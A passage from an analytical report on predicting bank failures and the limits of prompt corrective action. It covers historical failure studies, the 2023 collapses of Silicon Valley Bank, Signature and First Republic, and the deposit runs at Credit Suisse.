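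Correia and colleagues count a failure as involving a run if deposits fell by more than 7.5 percent. In the early period, their model predicted these failures almost as well as all failures, with an in-sample AUC of 0.855. If runs struck healthy banks at random, as Diamond and Dybvig's model allows, the banks' accounts could not have predicted them so well. The result fits Goldstein and Pauzner's model, in which depositors bring down a bank that is weak but still solvent. To find out how often that happened, Correia and colleagues looked at what the failed banks' assets turned out to be worth.

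Receivers collected an average of only 52 percent of the book value of those assets. They had time to get a fair price, since the median receivership lasted six years. Some of the shortfall may still have come from the closure itself, because a receiver may be worse than the bank's managers at collecting its loans. The authors therefore count a bank as insolvent, with or without a run, if

R ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + v) < ℓ

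Here R is what the receiver collected per dollar of book assets, and ρ is the fraction of value that receivership destroyed. The term v is the bank's extra value as a going business, expressed as a fraction of its assets, and ℓ is its debt per dollar of assets.

Suppose a bank owed 85 cents per dollar of assets and the receiver collected 52 cents. If receivership destroyed 10 percent of the value and the going business was worth an extra 5 percent, the bank was worth about 61 cents before it closed, far less than it owed. If the receiver had collected 75 cents, the bank would have been worth 87.5 cents before it closed, and therefore solvent.

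Nobody can observe ρ or v for a failed bank, so the authors tried a range of values.

| Assumed ρ and v | Failed banks that were insolvent anyway | Failures that a run on a solvent bank could explain |
|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 81% | under 8% |
| both 5% | 68% | 13% |
| both 10% | 54% | 22% |

The remaining banks were solvent by this test but lost few deposits, so a run can't explain their failure either. Even under the last assumption, runs on solvent banks explain fewer than a quarter of failures. The final version of the study, *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*), reaches the same conclusion for banks that suffered runs, unless receivership destroyed a large part of their value.

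At the time, the Comptroller's office attributed less than 2 percent of the failures it classified to runs, and most of the rest to local economic conditions, losses, fraud and bad management. However, it classified no failures from 1932 or 1933 and only some from 1929 to 1931, so the evidence is weakest for the years when runs were worst.

The study also covers only runs that ended in failure. Before deposit insurance, a solvent bank could suspend withdrawals while it raised cash, often with help from other banks, so runs on healthy banks may have been more common than the failures suggest. Suspensions could disrupt payments and business even when every bank survived.

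### Predicting failure and predicting its date

The evidence supports the claim that a weak bank is likely to fail within some years much more strongly than the claim that anyone can foresee the date. Of the banks in the worst 5 percent on both measures, 73 percent were still open three years later. Spread evenly, a 27 percent risk over three years is a little under 1 percent a month, and at that rate the chance of failure would take more than six years to reach one half. An overseer could correctly judge that a bank was in serious danger and still not know which month to prepare for.

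Before deposit insurance, many banks failed only when they were insolvent and also faced a run. The insolvency developed over years and was visible in the accounts, but the run determined the date of failure. Failures in that period were spread almost evenly over the days of the week.

Today supervisors usually choose the date a bank closes. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), a companion study covering 2000 to 2023, reports that all but 28 of 557 failed commercial banks closed on a Friday, the day the FDIC prefers. This makes modern failures easier to predict, because a bank that would once have closed when depositors withdrew their money now stays open until its supervisor acts, and its accounts keep getting worse in the meantime. In the crisis that began in 2008, failures peaked in 2010.

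The companion study also uses supervisors' confidential ratings. Examiners grade each bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient), based on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. In the last year before failure, banks were rated 5 in 70 percent of cases and 1 or 2 in only 7 percent. Silicon Valley Bank, rated 2, was one of the exceptions. The ratings predict failure within a year with an out-of-sample AUC of 0.96, slightly better than the public accounts. This result is partly circular, because the agencies that assign the ratings also help decide when to close the banks.

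Over longer periods, the ratings predict failure less accurately than the accounts do. For failures two to three years ahead, the out-of-sample AUC is 0.76 for the ratings and 0.83 for a model based on the accounts. At four to five years, it is 0.66 for the ratings and 0.78 for the model. Banks with the fastest loan growth are the most likely to fail within five years, but their ratings are only slightly worse than average. Examiners may overlook the danger while the loans are still performing, or they may see it but find it hard to restrain a profitable bank.

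An overseer using a ladder needs to know that the lead time will exceed the response time, but doesn't need to know the date of failure. A forecast that a bank is likely to fail within three years isn't enough, because the bank could still fail next week. Correia and colleagues argue that the predictability of failure supports active use of PCA, such as limits on dividends and noncore funding at weak banks. Their conclusion follows for measures an overseer can take years ahead. For measures on the lower rungs, the overseer also has to know that the bank will survive long enough for them to work.

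### Whether depositors are still slow

Some of the long lead time in these data came from depositors who were slow to react. Before deposit insurance, depositors in failed banks lost an average of 34 percent of their money, and the financial statements that predicted the failures were public. Correia and colleagues calculate that between a fifth and a half of failing banks should have had to pay depositors more than 5 percentage points of extra interest a year to compensate for the risk. Almost no bank in a 1929 sample paid that much extra. The researchers suspect that depositors were inattentive or that obstacles kept the information from them.

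If depositors had acted on the banks' accounts, they would have run at the first clear sign of trouble. The banks would have failed soon afterwards, with no long decline for a model to detect. Bank failures are therefore predictable partly because depositors do not act on the warning signs in the accounts.

This limits how far the evidence applies now that customers can move money instantly by phone. The link between bad loans and insolvency doesn't depend on payment technology, but the delay between insolvency and the run might. The early data record only the total fall in deposits since the last annual report, so they can't show whether a bank lost, say, 20 percent of its deposits over six months or in an afternoon.

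The modern data include the failures of 2023, but large outflows are too rare to show whether depositors' behavior has changed. Only about 1 percent of the 483 banks that have failed since 2007 lost more than 20 percent of their deposits. Insurance still protects most depositors at failing banks, so this uncertainty mainly concerns banks with large uninsured deposits.

### Slow decline and a ladder that still failed

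The failures after 2007 were a fair test of PCA, because most of the banks had declined over years and PCA was already in force. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required GAO to study the results. According to CLMR's *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework*, GAO examined how PCA had affected the insurance fund, how well its thresholds and other indicators helped regulators deal with troubled banks, and how to improve PCA.

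The losses to the insurance fund show how far PCA fell short of Benston and Kaufman's goal of closing banks at no cost to the public. The companion study by Correia and colleagues gives the cost of each of 846 failures since 1993 as a share of the bank's assets.

| | 1993–2007 | 2008–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 304 | 542 |
| Average cost to the fund | 22% | 23% |
| Failures that cost the fund nothing | 11% | 2% |
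| Failures that cost more than 20% of assets | 36% | 58% |

Only about one in fifty bank failures after 2007 met PCA's original goal. PCA may still have reduced the cost of these failures, but nobody knows what they would have cost without it.

More than 80 percent of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 had received a public enforcement order of some kind from a federal agency, compared with about 35 percent of those that survived. Only about 25 percent of the failed banks had received a public order under PCA. The other 75 percent may still have faced PCA restrictions, because some apply automatically when a bank's capital falls, without a public order. But in most cases the strongest measures came too late or never came.

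Correia and colleagues suggest that timing is the reason. The legal triggers depend on capital, and many banks became critically undercapitalized only just before they failed, after years of losses. Among banks that failed after 2007, the ratio of capital to assets fell by about 9 percentage points in the five years before failure, or 0.45 points a quarter on average. Even spread over five years, that decline was slightly faster than the 0.4 points a quarter at which PCA's rungs stop leaving time for an approved capital restoration plan. A bank that reported most of its losses near the end would have had even less time on the last rungs.

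Reported capital lagged behind the real decline because banks have considerable freedom in deciding when to recognize a loss. A bank has to estimate how many of its loans will go bad and set money aside for them, and a weak bank has good reason to keep that estimate low. Examiners often correct the estimates. After an examination in the year before failure, a bank had a 30 percent chance of revising its reported capital downward in the next quarter and about a 3 percent chance of revising it upward. These revisions account for about 4 of the 9 points of decline. Examinations in that last year began an average of 177 days apart, so a decline could stay hidden for months and then appear in the accounts all at once.

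Banks' final accounts often still overstated the value of their assets. Suppose a bank with $100 million of assets closes at PCA's bottom threshold, with $2 million of capital, and the FDIC loses $23 million. The assets and the rest of the business would have brought in only about $75 million toward the bank's $98 million of debts. Some of the $23 million comes from legal costs and from selling to buyers who cannot pay full value, so it overstates the loss hidden in the accounts. Even so, capital equal to 2% of assets is small compared with the error it has to absorb.

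The supervisor therefore helps produce the indicator that is supposed to compel it to act. In the revised abstract of the companion study, Correia and colleagues write that closure decisions typically depend on hard information about capital, and that supervision itself produces part of this information. A lenient examiner can accept a bank's estimate of its losses and so delay a trigger without breaking any rule. The 1991 law reduced supervisors' discretion over what to do at each rung but left them discretion over when a bank reaches it. In a discussion of the study, Tomy (2026) asks how much discretion examiners use in their ratings, how researchers could measure it and what its consequences are.

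The companion study estimates some of those consequences using the timing of bank examinations. Many state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examiners, and federal examiners tend to be stricter. If a state agency had led a bank's last examination before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the bank was likely to get a federal examination early in the crisis, for reasons unrelated to its health. Banks last examined by a state agency and banks last examined by a federal one looked alike beforehand, so comparing them shows the effect of stricter examination, at least for banks with less than $10 billion in assets.

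Banks with stricter supervision recognized more losses, paid out less in dividends and were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, in a sample where 3.4 percent failed overall. Their supervisors closed failing banks about a year sooner, and the cost to the insurance fund was lower by about 9 percent of assets, although this estimate is imprecise. In the study's appendix, estimates of the saving based on 116 failures range from 7 to 13 percent, depending on the method.

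That year came from recognizing losses and closing banks sooner, under the same PCA thresholds. But the banks with stricter supervision also cut lending, staff and branches during the crisis. They cut even business loans, which had lower default rates at the time, so some borrowers probably lost credit that they would have repaid.

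## The two-day run on Silicon Valley Bank

California's bank regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) on the morning of Friday, March 10, 2023, the day after customers withdrew a quarter of its deposits. The bank had reported about $209 billion of assets at the end of 2022. When it closed, it was still classified under PCA as well capitalized, the top category, as it had been throughout the five years in which examiners recorded its weaknesses.

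SVB's condition worsened for about a year after a period of very fast growth, but the run that closed it took two days. Whether the failure counts as sudden depends on whether an overseer was supposed to be watching the year-long decline or the two-day run.

### The slow clock, from 2018 to February 2023

SVB served technology and life sciences start-ups and the venture capital funds that invested in them. When investors put large sums into such companies in 2020 and 2021, the companies deposited the money at SVB. The bank's assets rose from just over $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). SVB's holding company grew by 271 percent in the three years to the end of 2021, compared with 29 percent for the US banking industry.

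Companies often keep far more in an account than the $250,000 the FDIC insures. At the end of 2022, about 94 percent of SVB's deposits were uninsured, compared with 41 percent at other large banks, according to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure.

SVB put much of this money into long-dated Treasury bonds and government-backed mortgage bonds. These carried almost no risk of default, but the price of a fixed-rate bond falls when market rates rise. Interest rates rose from 0.25 percent in March 2022 to 4.5 percent that December. SVB's unrealized losses, the fall in value of bonds it had not sold, grew from $1.6 billion at the end of 2021 to $17.7 billion a year later.

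Most of that loss did not appear on the balance sheet. If a bank intends to keep a bond until it matures, it can classify the bond as held to maturity and record it at cost. The bank must disclose the unrealized loss in its financial statements, but the loss doesn't reduce its reported assets. A bond classified as available for sale appears on the balance sheet at its market price. Held-to-maturity bonds accounted for $15.2 billion of SVB's $17.7 billion loss. If the bank had sold some of them, it would generally have had to reclassify the rest and show the whole loss at once.

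When SVB's internal measures showed danger, its managers changed the measures. The bank had breached its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* describes how managers dealt with a breach in April 2022 by changing their assumptions about how long deposits would stay. They also removed hedges that would have paid out as rates rose. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests, and managers switched to milder assumptions. An overseer who relied on these models would have wrongly concluded that the bank's position had improved.

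Examiners noticed many of the weaknesses. The table shows how long before the closure they, or other Fed staff, raised some of them.

| Date | Event | Days before closure |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, 2019 | Examiners criticize SVB's management of liquidity risk but rate its liquidity 1 (strong) | 1,465 |
| November 2, 2021 | Examiners issue six findings on liquidity | 493 |
| May 31, 2022 | Examiners issue three findings on governance and risk management | 283 |
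| August 17, 2022 | Examiners lower the bank's overall rating from 2 to 3 | 205 |
| November 15, 2022 | Examiners call the bank's interest-rate models unreliable | 115 |
| February 14, 2023 | Fed staff brief the Board of Governors on SVB's bond losses | 24 |

The August 2022 downgrade was the first since 2017. It replaced the rating of 2 listed for SVB in Correia and colleagues' data. Examiners had discussed downgrades in late 2021, but Fed officials postponed the ratings by six months to gather more evidence.

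Along with the downgrade, examiners announced a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement about what a bank must fix. The Fed worked on it for more than seven months, and the draft is dated March 10, 2023, the day the bank closed. By then SVB had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks had.

One ladder did lead to action in September 2022, when the Fed notified the holding company that it was not "well managed", a status that depends on examiners' ratings. This barred the company from activities such as buying other financial companies, but it didn't address the risks from its bonds or its depositors.

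Some of the examiners' tools did not suit SVB. One common measure of stable funding was the ratio of core deposits to assets. Core deposits exclude large fixed-term deposits and those placed by brokers, but they include large, uninsured checking accounts, so SVB's funding looked steady. The recommended hours from a scheduling model designed for small banks were 3,920 for work on SVB's lending in 2019 and 50 for work on its liquidity.

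### The fast clock, from March 8 to March 10

SVB's deposits had been shrinking for a year as venture funding declined and clients spent their cash. They fell from more than $200 billion at the end of March 2022 to about $166 billion just before the run.

On Wednesday, March 8, the holding company announced that it had sold $21 billion of available-for-sale bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion. It planned to raise $2.25 billion by selling shares, and said that two credit rating agencies were considering negative action. The same day, Silvergate, a smaller bank that served cryptocurrency firms, said it would wind down.

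Depositors took the announcement as a sign of distress. Venture capital funds reportedly advised the companies they had invested in to withdraw their money, and customers discussed the bank's solvency on social media. On Thursday depositors withdrew $42 billion, which was more than the bank had lost in deposits over the previous eleven months and nearly three times its capital.

By Friday morning SVB expected depositors to request another $100 billion. Withdrawals over the two days would have taken about 85 percent of its deposits, and the bank had neither the cash nor the collateral to meet them. Judging from its holding company's year-end accounts, it had about $91 billion of held-to-maturity bonds, which would have raised only about $76 billion at market prices.

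SVB might have borrowed more against its bonds, but it did not test its access to the discount window, the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility, in 2022. It also lacked the arrangements it needed to post collateral. The Fed concluded that better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly.

### Why no rung was triggered

At the end of 2022, SVB reported $15.5 billion of equity, or 7.4 percent of its assets, after deducting losses on its available-for-sale bonds. Regulators did not deduct those losses when they measured its capital. The Fed estimated the difference at about $1.9 billion, which implies regulatory capital of about $17.4 billion, or 8.3 percent of assets, above the 5 percent a bank needs to be well capitalized. The holding company, which consisted almost entirely of the bank, had common equity equal to 12 percent of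 its risk-weighted assets. On that measure, a bank needs total capital of 10 percent to be well capitalized.

The loss announced on March 8 lowered the leverage ratio to roughly 7.5 percent, still far above the threshold. The next Call Report was not due until April 30, seven weeks after the closure.

In principle, the Fed could have used SVB's unsatisfactory management rating from August 2022 to lower the bank's capital category for unsafe practices, but only by one level, to "adequately capitalized."

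In February 2023, Fed staff told the Board of Governors that SVB's unrealized bond losses had equaled 110 percent of its capital in the third quarter of 2022. Counting those losses, the bank had no capital left.

This overstates the damage slightly, because a loss can reduce later taxes if the bank has profits to tax. The Fed's estimate for the available-for-sale bonds implies a tax saving of about a quarter of the loss. The table below shows the leverage ratio with and without that saving. It assumes regulatory capital of 8 percent of assets until September 2022 and estimates the March and June losses by linear interpolation between the known losses in December 2021 and September 2022.

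| Quarter-end | Report due | Ratio without bond losses | With losses, before tax | With losses, after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2021 | January 30, 2022 | 8% | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| March 31, 2022 | April 30, 2022 | 8% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| June 30, 2022 | July 30, 2022 | 8% | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| September 30, 2022 | October 30, 2022 | 8% | −0.8% | 1.3% |
| December 31, 2022 | January 30, 2023 | 8.3% | −0.1% | about 2% |

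On the after-tax figures, SVB would have become undercapitalized on July 30, 2022 and critically undercapitalized on October 30, 2022, which was 131 days before its closure. The October date is better supported because it is based on the losses that Fed staff reported. The 90-day deadline for appointing a receiver or documenting an alternative would have passed on January 28, 2023, about six weeks before the run.

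A ladder that counted bond losses would therefore have given warning, but its rungs would have helped little. By these estimates, SVB lost about two points of capital a quarter after tax, five times the pace that PCA's rungs can handle. It would have gone from well capitalized to undercapitalized to critically undercapitalized in three consecutive reports.

Acting on the warning could also have started the run. Depositors could already read about the losses in SVB's financial statements, but few seem to have reacted until March. If the Fed had ordered the bank to raise capital in October, the announcement might have caused the same panic five months earlier. A rule in force from 2018 might have worked better, because managers who knew that bond losses would count against them would have had a reason to buy shorter bonds or keep their hedges.

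Before 2019, a bank of SVB's size would have had to count losses on its available-for-sale bonds against its capital, but not losses on bonds held to maturity. SVB would still have been well capitalized under that rule at the end of 2022, with a capital ratio of about 7.4 percent. The older liquidity rule required large banks to hold enough easily sold assets to cover a month of stressed withdrawals. But the Fed estimates that SVB would have fallen short of that requirement by 9 percent in December 2022 and 17 percent in February 2023.

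### Earlier runs on large banks

In *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (St. Louis Fed, 2023), the economist Jonathan Rose compares the run with earlier ones. These include the runs on Continental Illinois, about the eighth-largest US bank in 1984, and on Washington Mutual and Wachovia, the sixth- and fourth-largest in 2008. The last column below shows his outflow figures divided by the number of business days.

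| Bank | Share of deposits insured | Deposits withdrawn | Business days | Average per business day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, 1984 | 15% | 30% | 7 | 4.3% |
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | 74% | 10.1% | 12 | 0.8% |
| Wachovia, 2008 | 61% | 4.4% | 15 | 0.3% |
| SVB, 2023 | 6% | 25%, with 62% more expected | 1 | 25% |

SVB lost deposits about six times as fast as Continental and thirty times as fast as Washington Mutual. Rose doubts that people's ability to move money by phone accounts for most of the difference. Large companies already had electronic access to their accounts by the late 1970s, and Continental's customers emptied their accounts by wire from around the world while its lobby stayed calm. Even in the 1930s, much of the money that left banks went by wire transfer. Rose estimates that newer technology lets smaller depositors withdraw their money several hours or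 a day or two sooner.

He puts more weight on who the depositors were. Continental's depositors came from many industries, while SVB's worked in the same industry, often shared investors, and talked to one another during the run. SVB's ten largest depositors held an average of $1.3 billion each, although together they held only 8 percent of deposits.

This argument is fairly convincing because Continental also had large, mostly uninsured depositors who could withdraw electronically, yet its run took more than a week. But SVB's customers used phones and social media to coordinate, so the effect of their connections is hard to separate from the effect of the technology. The distinction matters to an overseer because, if the connections caused the speed, only a few banks are exposed to such runs, and an examiner can identify them from their customer lists.

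Even the slower runs of 2008 were too fast for prompt corrective action (PCA). Washington Mutual's run lasted 16 days, and an undercapitalized bank has 45 days just to submit a plan. The speed of SVB's run mattered more for emergency measures, such as arranging a loan or finding a buyer over a weekend, because the run began on a Thursday and the bank failed that Friday.

### Which banks lost deposits in March 2023

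SVB's collapse set off runs elsewhere. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, used records of payments between banks to trace deposits day by day and identified 22 banks that suffered runs that month, two of which failed. Relatively few depositors, with large balances, made the withdrawals, moving their money to the largest banks or out of the banking system.

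These runs were also short. The payment data show highly unusual outflows only on Friday, March 10, and Monday, March 13, according to Liberty Street Economics (2024), the New York Fed's research blog.

Cipriani and colleagues reported in a December 2024 version of the paper that banks that suffered runs tended to have weak balance sheets, but many equally weak banks had no run. Banks with publicly traded shares were more likely to suffer one. The researchers take this as evidence of coordination, since every depositor can see a falling share price at the same time. The weak banks that had no run are a further source of false alarms for a ladder based on balance sheets alone.

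The surviving banks got through by borrowing, including from the discount window, and by offering depositors higher rates. They did not sell their bonds, which would have turned paper losses into real ones. Their survival doesn't prove that they were sound, because the Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC took extraordinary measures over the weekend of March 11 to stop the panic, and nobody knows how many of the other 20 banks would have lasted without those measures.

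Signature Bank in New York, the other bank that failed, had about $110 billion of assets. It had grown by 134 percent between 2019 and 2021 and did a lot of business with cryptocurrency firms. Only 10 percent of its deposits were insured, and its 60 largest depositors held about 40 percent of the total. On March 10, customers withdrew 20 percent of its deposits within hours, in about 1,600 transactions averaging $11.6 million. New York's regulator closed the bank that Sunday. GAO counts 69 concerns that FDIC examiners had raised with Signature since January 2018, and the examiners had clearly explained the cause and likely consequences of most of them. Under guidance that the FDIC adopted after the failure, examiners would have had to consider stronger action as early as 2019.

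### Whether SVB was solvent when the run began

On one reading, SVB could have survived if its depositors hadn't run. It had positive equity, and its bonds would have repaid their face value if it could have held them to maturity. Investors weren't expecting a collapse. On March 1, 2023, 23 of the 24 analysts who covered the shares rated them "buy" or "hold". Many similarly weak banks escaped a run, which also suggests that SVB's failure was not inevitable.

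Others hold that SVB was already insolvent at market values, a view associated with the economists Erica Jiang, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru. The bond losses and the pressure on the bank's income both support this view. A bank that owns old, low-yielding bonds can still do well if its depositors accept little or no interest, because such deposits become more valuable as market rates rise. SVB was losing this advantage as its customers moved into accounts that paid interest and its borrowing from other sources rose from $121 million in early 2022 to $18.4 billion in October. That month its managers told examiners they expected net interest income to fall.

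The cost of the failure doesn't settle whether SVB was insolvent before it closed. In May 2023 the FDIC estimated its loss at $16.1 billion. Based on the year-end balance sheet, that implies SVB's assets would bring in about 85 cents per dollar of book value, while it owed about 93 cents. By Correia and colleagues' test, the bank was insolvent if closing it destroyed no value. But if receivership destroyed 5 percent of its value and the going business was worth an extra 5 percent, SVB was worth about 94 cents before it closed and was just solvent.

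The two readings are close, because SVB could hold its bonds to maturity only if depositors left their money in place, and the bond losses gave uninsured depositors a good reason to withdraw it. SVB may have been the weak but viable kind of bank in Goldstein and Pauzner's model. It lost little of its value in the week it failed. The bond losses had appeared in the notes to its accounts since 2022, and the run determined when they caused the bank to fail.

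### Whether supervisors could have prevented it

The Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" by the bank and said its own supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. It also blamed its own policy changes. After a 2018 law relaxed the rules for mid-sized banks, staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Scheduled supervision hours for SVB fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, while the bank grew rapidly.

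GAO reviewed 16 concerns that Fed examiners had sent to SVB and judged that all of them clearly explained what the bank had to correct. The weak point was escalation, the step from telling a bank about a problem to forcing it to act. Examiners were supposed to consider how many concerns were open and how serious they were, but the Fed's procedures set no threshold for either. SVB had 17 open concerns at the end of 2019, three of them about liquidity and risk management.

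GAO recommended measurable criteria, but Fed officials replied that fixed criteria could limit examiners' discretion when new risks emerge. In August 2026, Fed staff told GAO that they were still evaluating the procedures.

The failure was harder to prevent than the long list of warnings suggests, because a cheap remedy was available only briefly. At the end of 2021, SVB's unrealized losses were only $1.6 billion, so it could have sold long bonds or bought protection against further losses at little cost. By September 2022 the losses exceeded its capital, and supervisors could only have made it raise new money, find a buyer or close. The August 2022 downgrade came near the end of the period when a cheap remedy was possible.

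Many of the warnings were also about problems other than interest-rate risk. The draft memorandum covered the board, risk management, information technology, liquidity management, outside suppliers and internal audit, but did not list interest-rate risk. Examiners had noticed deficiencies in how SVB handled that risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, yet they issued no formal finding until November 2022. Escalating the existing findings faster might have improved SVB's liquidity planning without reducing its bond losses. The Fed's surveillance staff had identified the bond problem by June 2022, but the examiners in charge of SVB did not change their priorities in response.

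Tarullo argues that supervision is prone to occasional serious failures even when an agency's leaders want it to be tough. Outsiders can't easily see the risks inside a bank, and an agency's leaders can't easily see whether their examiners are finding those risks. Leaders respond by standardizing the work, which may discourage the judgment that supervision depends on. Tarullo also points out that Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks, so after almost any failure people can say that supervisors should have done more. He cautions against reading too much into a few case studies.

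SVB's record gives his argument some support. One Reserve Bank employee called the scheduling model's recommended hours "a detrimental handcuff", although other staff said examiners could challenge them. The shortcomings at SVB, Signature and First Republic, a third large bank that failed that spring, also persisted while appointees of both parties led the agencies.

Supervision of SVB remained slow after the bank joined the Fed's large-bank program in 2021, which suggests that lenient policy wasn't the whole problem. Examiners spent 24,719 hours on the bank in 2022, more than three times as many as in 2019. They issued more findings and downgraded the bank, but couldn't finish an informal agreement in seven months. Habits from the lenient years may explain part of that delay. The Federal Reserve also attributes it to a decision process in which staff sought consensus before changing a rating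 and needed approval from Washington for enforcement against a bank of that size.

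## How First Republic, Credit Suisse and Heartland Tri-State failed

Supervisors had more time to act at three other banks that collapsed in 2023 than they had at Silicon Valley Bank. First Republic, a San Francisco bank for wealthy customers, stayed open for 52 days after its run began. Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two large international banks, lost deposits in October 2022 and again in March 2023, and the authorities arranged its rescue 169 days after the first outflow began. At Heartland Tri-State, a small farm lender in Kansas, the chief executive transferred more than three times the bank's capital out of the bank in under six weeks. Regulators closed it a week after they learned of the transfers.

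### First Republic's seven weeks

First Republic had lost only 0.08 percent on all the loans it had made since 1985. But many of its mortgages carried low fixed rates, and after interest rates rose in 2022, its loans were worth $22 billion less than their book value and its bonds $5 billion less. About 68 percent of its $176 billion of deposits were uninsured. These figures come from the FDIC's review of its own supervision of the bank.

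Like most of SVB's bond losses, the fall in the loans' value did not reduce reported capital. The review's figures imply about $16 billion of capital and loan-loss reserves at the end of 2021, or 9 percent of assets. FDIC OIG (2023), a review for the agency's inspector general, found the bank well capitalized in every examination cycle.

The first clear sign of trouble came from the bank's own estimate of the economic value of its equity. This is the present value, at current interest rates, of everything the bank expects to receive minus everything it expects to pay. The bank also estimated how much of that value it would lose if rates rose further. For a rise of two percentage points, its limits on the estimated loss were 20 to 25 percent.

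| End of quarter, 2022 | Economic value of equity | Change if rates rose two more points |
|---|---|---|
| March | $16.7 billion | −12% |
| June | $13.6 billion | −33% |
| September | $8.1 billion | −82% |
| December | $6.9 billion | −117% |

The December value was 3.3 percent of assets, which would have made the bank undercapitalized on PCA's leverage scale. Even that estimate was probably too high. Losses on loans and bonds came to $27 billion, more than the bank's capital, so the estimate was positive only because it assumed the bank would keep cheap deposits that customers could withdraw, as at SVB.

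Managers discussed the breach of the limits in August 2022 and voted unanimously to do nothing. The board agreed in September. FDIC examiners learned of the estimates in August but did not discover until November that the board had accepted them. That autumn the agency lowered its internal assessment of the bank's risk to the insurance fund, but it left the official rating at 2 and the liquidity rating at 1 (strong), which had improved from 2 the year before. In its review, the FDIC calls the liquidity rating too generous. The inspector general found that the agency missed opportunities to act and to downgrade the bank earlier, according to Banking Exchange's *FDIC “Missed Opportunities” in First Republic Bank Supervision*.

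The run began the day SVB closed.

| Date, 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 9 | Deposits rise, probably with some money from SVB's customers |
| March 10 | Customers withdraw about $25 billion, or 17 percent of deposits by the FDIC's count |
| March 13 | Customers withdraw about $40 billion, and the share price falls 62 percent |
| March 16 | Eleven large banks place $30 billion of deposits at First Republic |
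| March 24 | Withdrawals since March 10 total $96 billion, but have stabilized |
| March 31 | Regulators cut the bank's rating from 2 to 3 |
| April 24 | The bank discloses that it lost more than $100 billion of deposits in the first quarter |
| April 26–28 | Customers withdraw more than $10 billion |
| April 28 | Regulators cut the rating from 3 to 5 |
| May 1 | California's regulator closes the bank, and JPMorgan Chase takes over its deposits and most of its assets |

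First Republic had seven weeks to find a buyer or raise capital, but its business changed drastically in the first two. Excluding the $30 billion from the large banks, uninsured deposits had fallen from $119.5 billion to about $21 billion by March 31. Withdrawals probably slowed partly because most of the customers with money at risk had already left.

First Republic filled the gap with loans from the Federal Reserve and a federal home loan bank, a cooperative that lends to its member banks. These loans kept First Republic open, but they were expensive. In January it had been paying an average of 1.63 percent on its deposits. Replacing $100 billion of them with borrowing at, say, 4.5 percent would cost roughly an extra $2.9 billion a year, more than 60 percent of the $4.6 billion of net interest income it had projected for the coming year.

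A lasting repair required someone to absorb the $27 billion loss. Selling the loans would have forced the bank to record the loss, and money from new shareholders would have gone toward covering it. A share sale in February, before the run, had raised just under $400 million. The bank's recovery plan of March 20 involved raising capital, shrinking the balance sheet and winning back depositors, but by late April it had not achieved any major part of the plan.

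The final downgrade moved First Republic into a stricter class of Federal Reserve borrower, whose collateral counts for less, and this removed the bank's remaining capacity to borrow. Cutting its rating to 5 in March would probably have closed the bank sooner. A downgrade could have helped only while the bank could still sell loans or shares on reasonable terms. The FDIC's reviewers think examiners could have pressed harder from the second half of 2021, although managers would probably have resisted while growth was strong and rates were low. The reviewers could not say whether earlier action would have saved the bank. The failure cost the insurance fund an estimated $15.6 billion.

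### Credit Suisse's two waves

Public information was enough to show that Credit Suisse was in trouble. The Expert Group on Banking Stability, a Swiss panel, lists years of scandals, flawed strategies, poor profits and management changes before the collapse. The bank lost 1.7 billion Swiss francs (CHF) in 2021 and CHF 7.3 billion in 2022. FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, gave it the highest risk rating, red, in 2020, according to FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023).

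Credit Suisse's capital ratios nevertheless stayed above the legal minimum. The group's common equity was 14.4 percent of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2021 and 13.5 percent in mid-2022. But at the end of 2022 investors valued its shares at CHF 11 billion, a quarter of its book equity.

The ratio was weakest at the parent bank, which owned the foreign subsidiaries, and there it also depended on a concession. New accounting rules required banks to value each subsidiary separately by 2020, but FINMA let Credit Suisse keep offsetting a fall in one subsidiary's value against a surplus in another when calculating its regulatory capital. This delayed write-downs, although FINMA repeatedly lowered the values it would accept. As a result, the ratio showed only part of a decline that FINMA knew about.

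FINMA had already taken many of the steps that a ladder would prescribe.

| Period | FINMA's measures |
|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | 108 on-site reviews, which produced 382 demands for correction, 113 of them high-risk or critical |
| 2020 | Stopped share buybacks and required more liquidity during the pandemic |
| 2021 | Capped the bank's risk-weighted assets and total exposure for a time, required extra capital and insisted on a lower dividend |
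| April–July 2022 | Demanded emergency plans to strengthen capital, and judged the bank's proposals insufficient |
| From October 2022 | Ran a crisis unit, prepared a forced restructuring and pressed the bank to prepare its own sale |

The liquidity requirement did help Credit Suisse. On October 1, 2022, a social media post about an unnamed investment bank in difficulty set off a wave of withdrawals. By the end of the year, customers had withdrawn CHF 138 billion of about CHF 370 billion in deposits, much of it in October. The bank survived on the buffer it had built since 2020. In November it raised CHF 4 billion of capital, roughly what it had lost in the third quarter.

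Deposits steadied in January and February. Then SVB failed, Credit Suisse had to delay its annual report over weak financial controls, and its largest shareholder ruled out putting in more money. Customers withdrew CHF 1.6 billion on Monday, March 13, and CHF 2.7 billion on Tuesday. On the next three days they withdrew CHF 13.2 billion, CHF 17.1 billion and CHF 10.1 billion.

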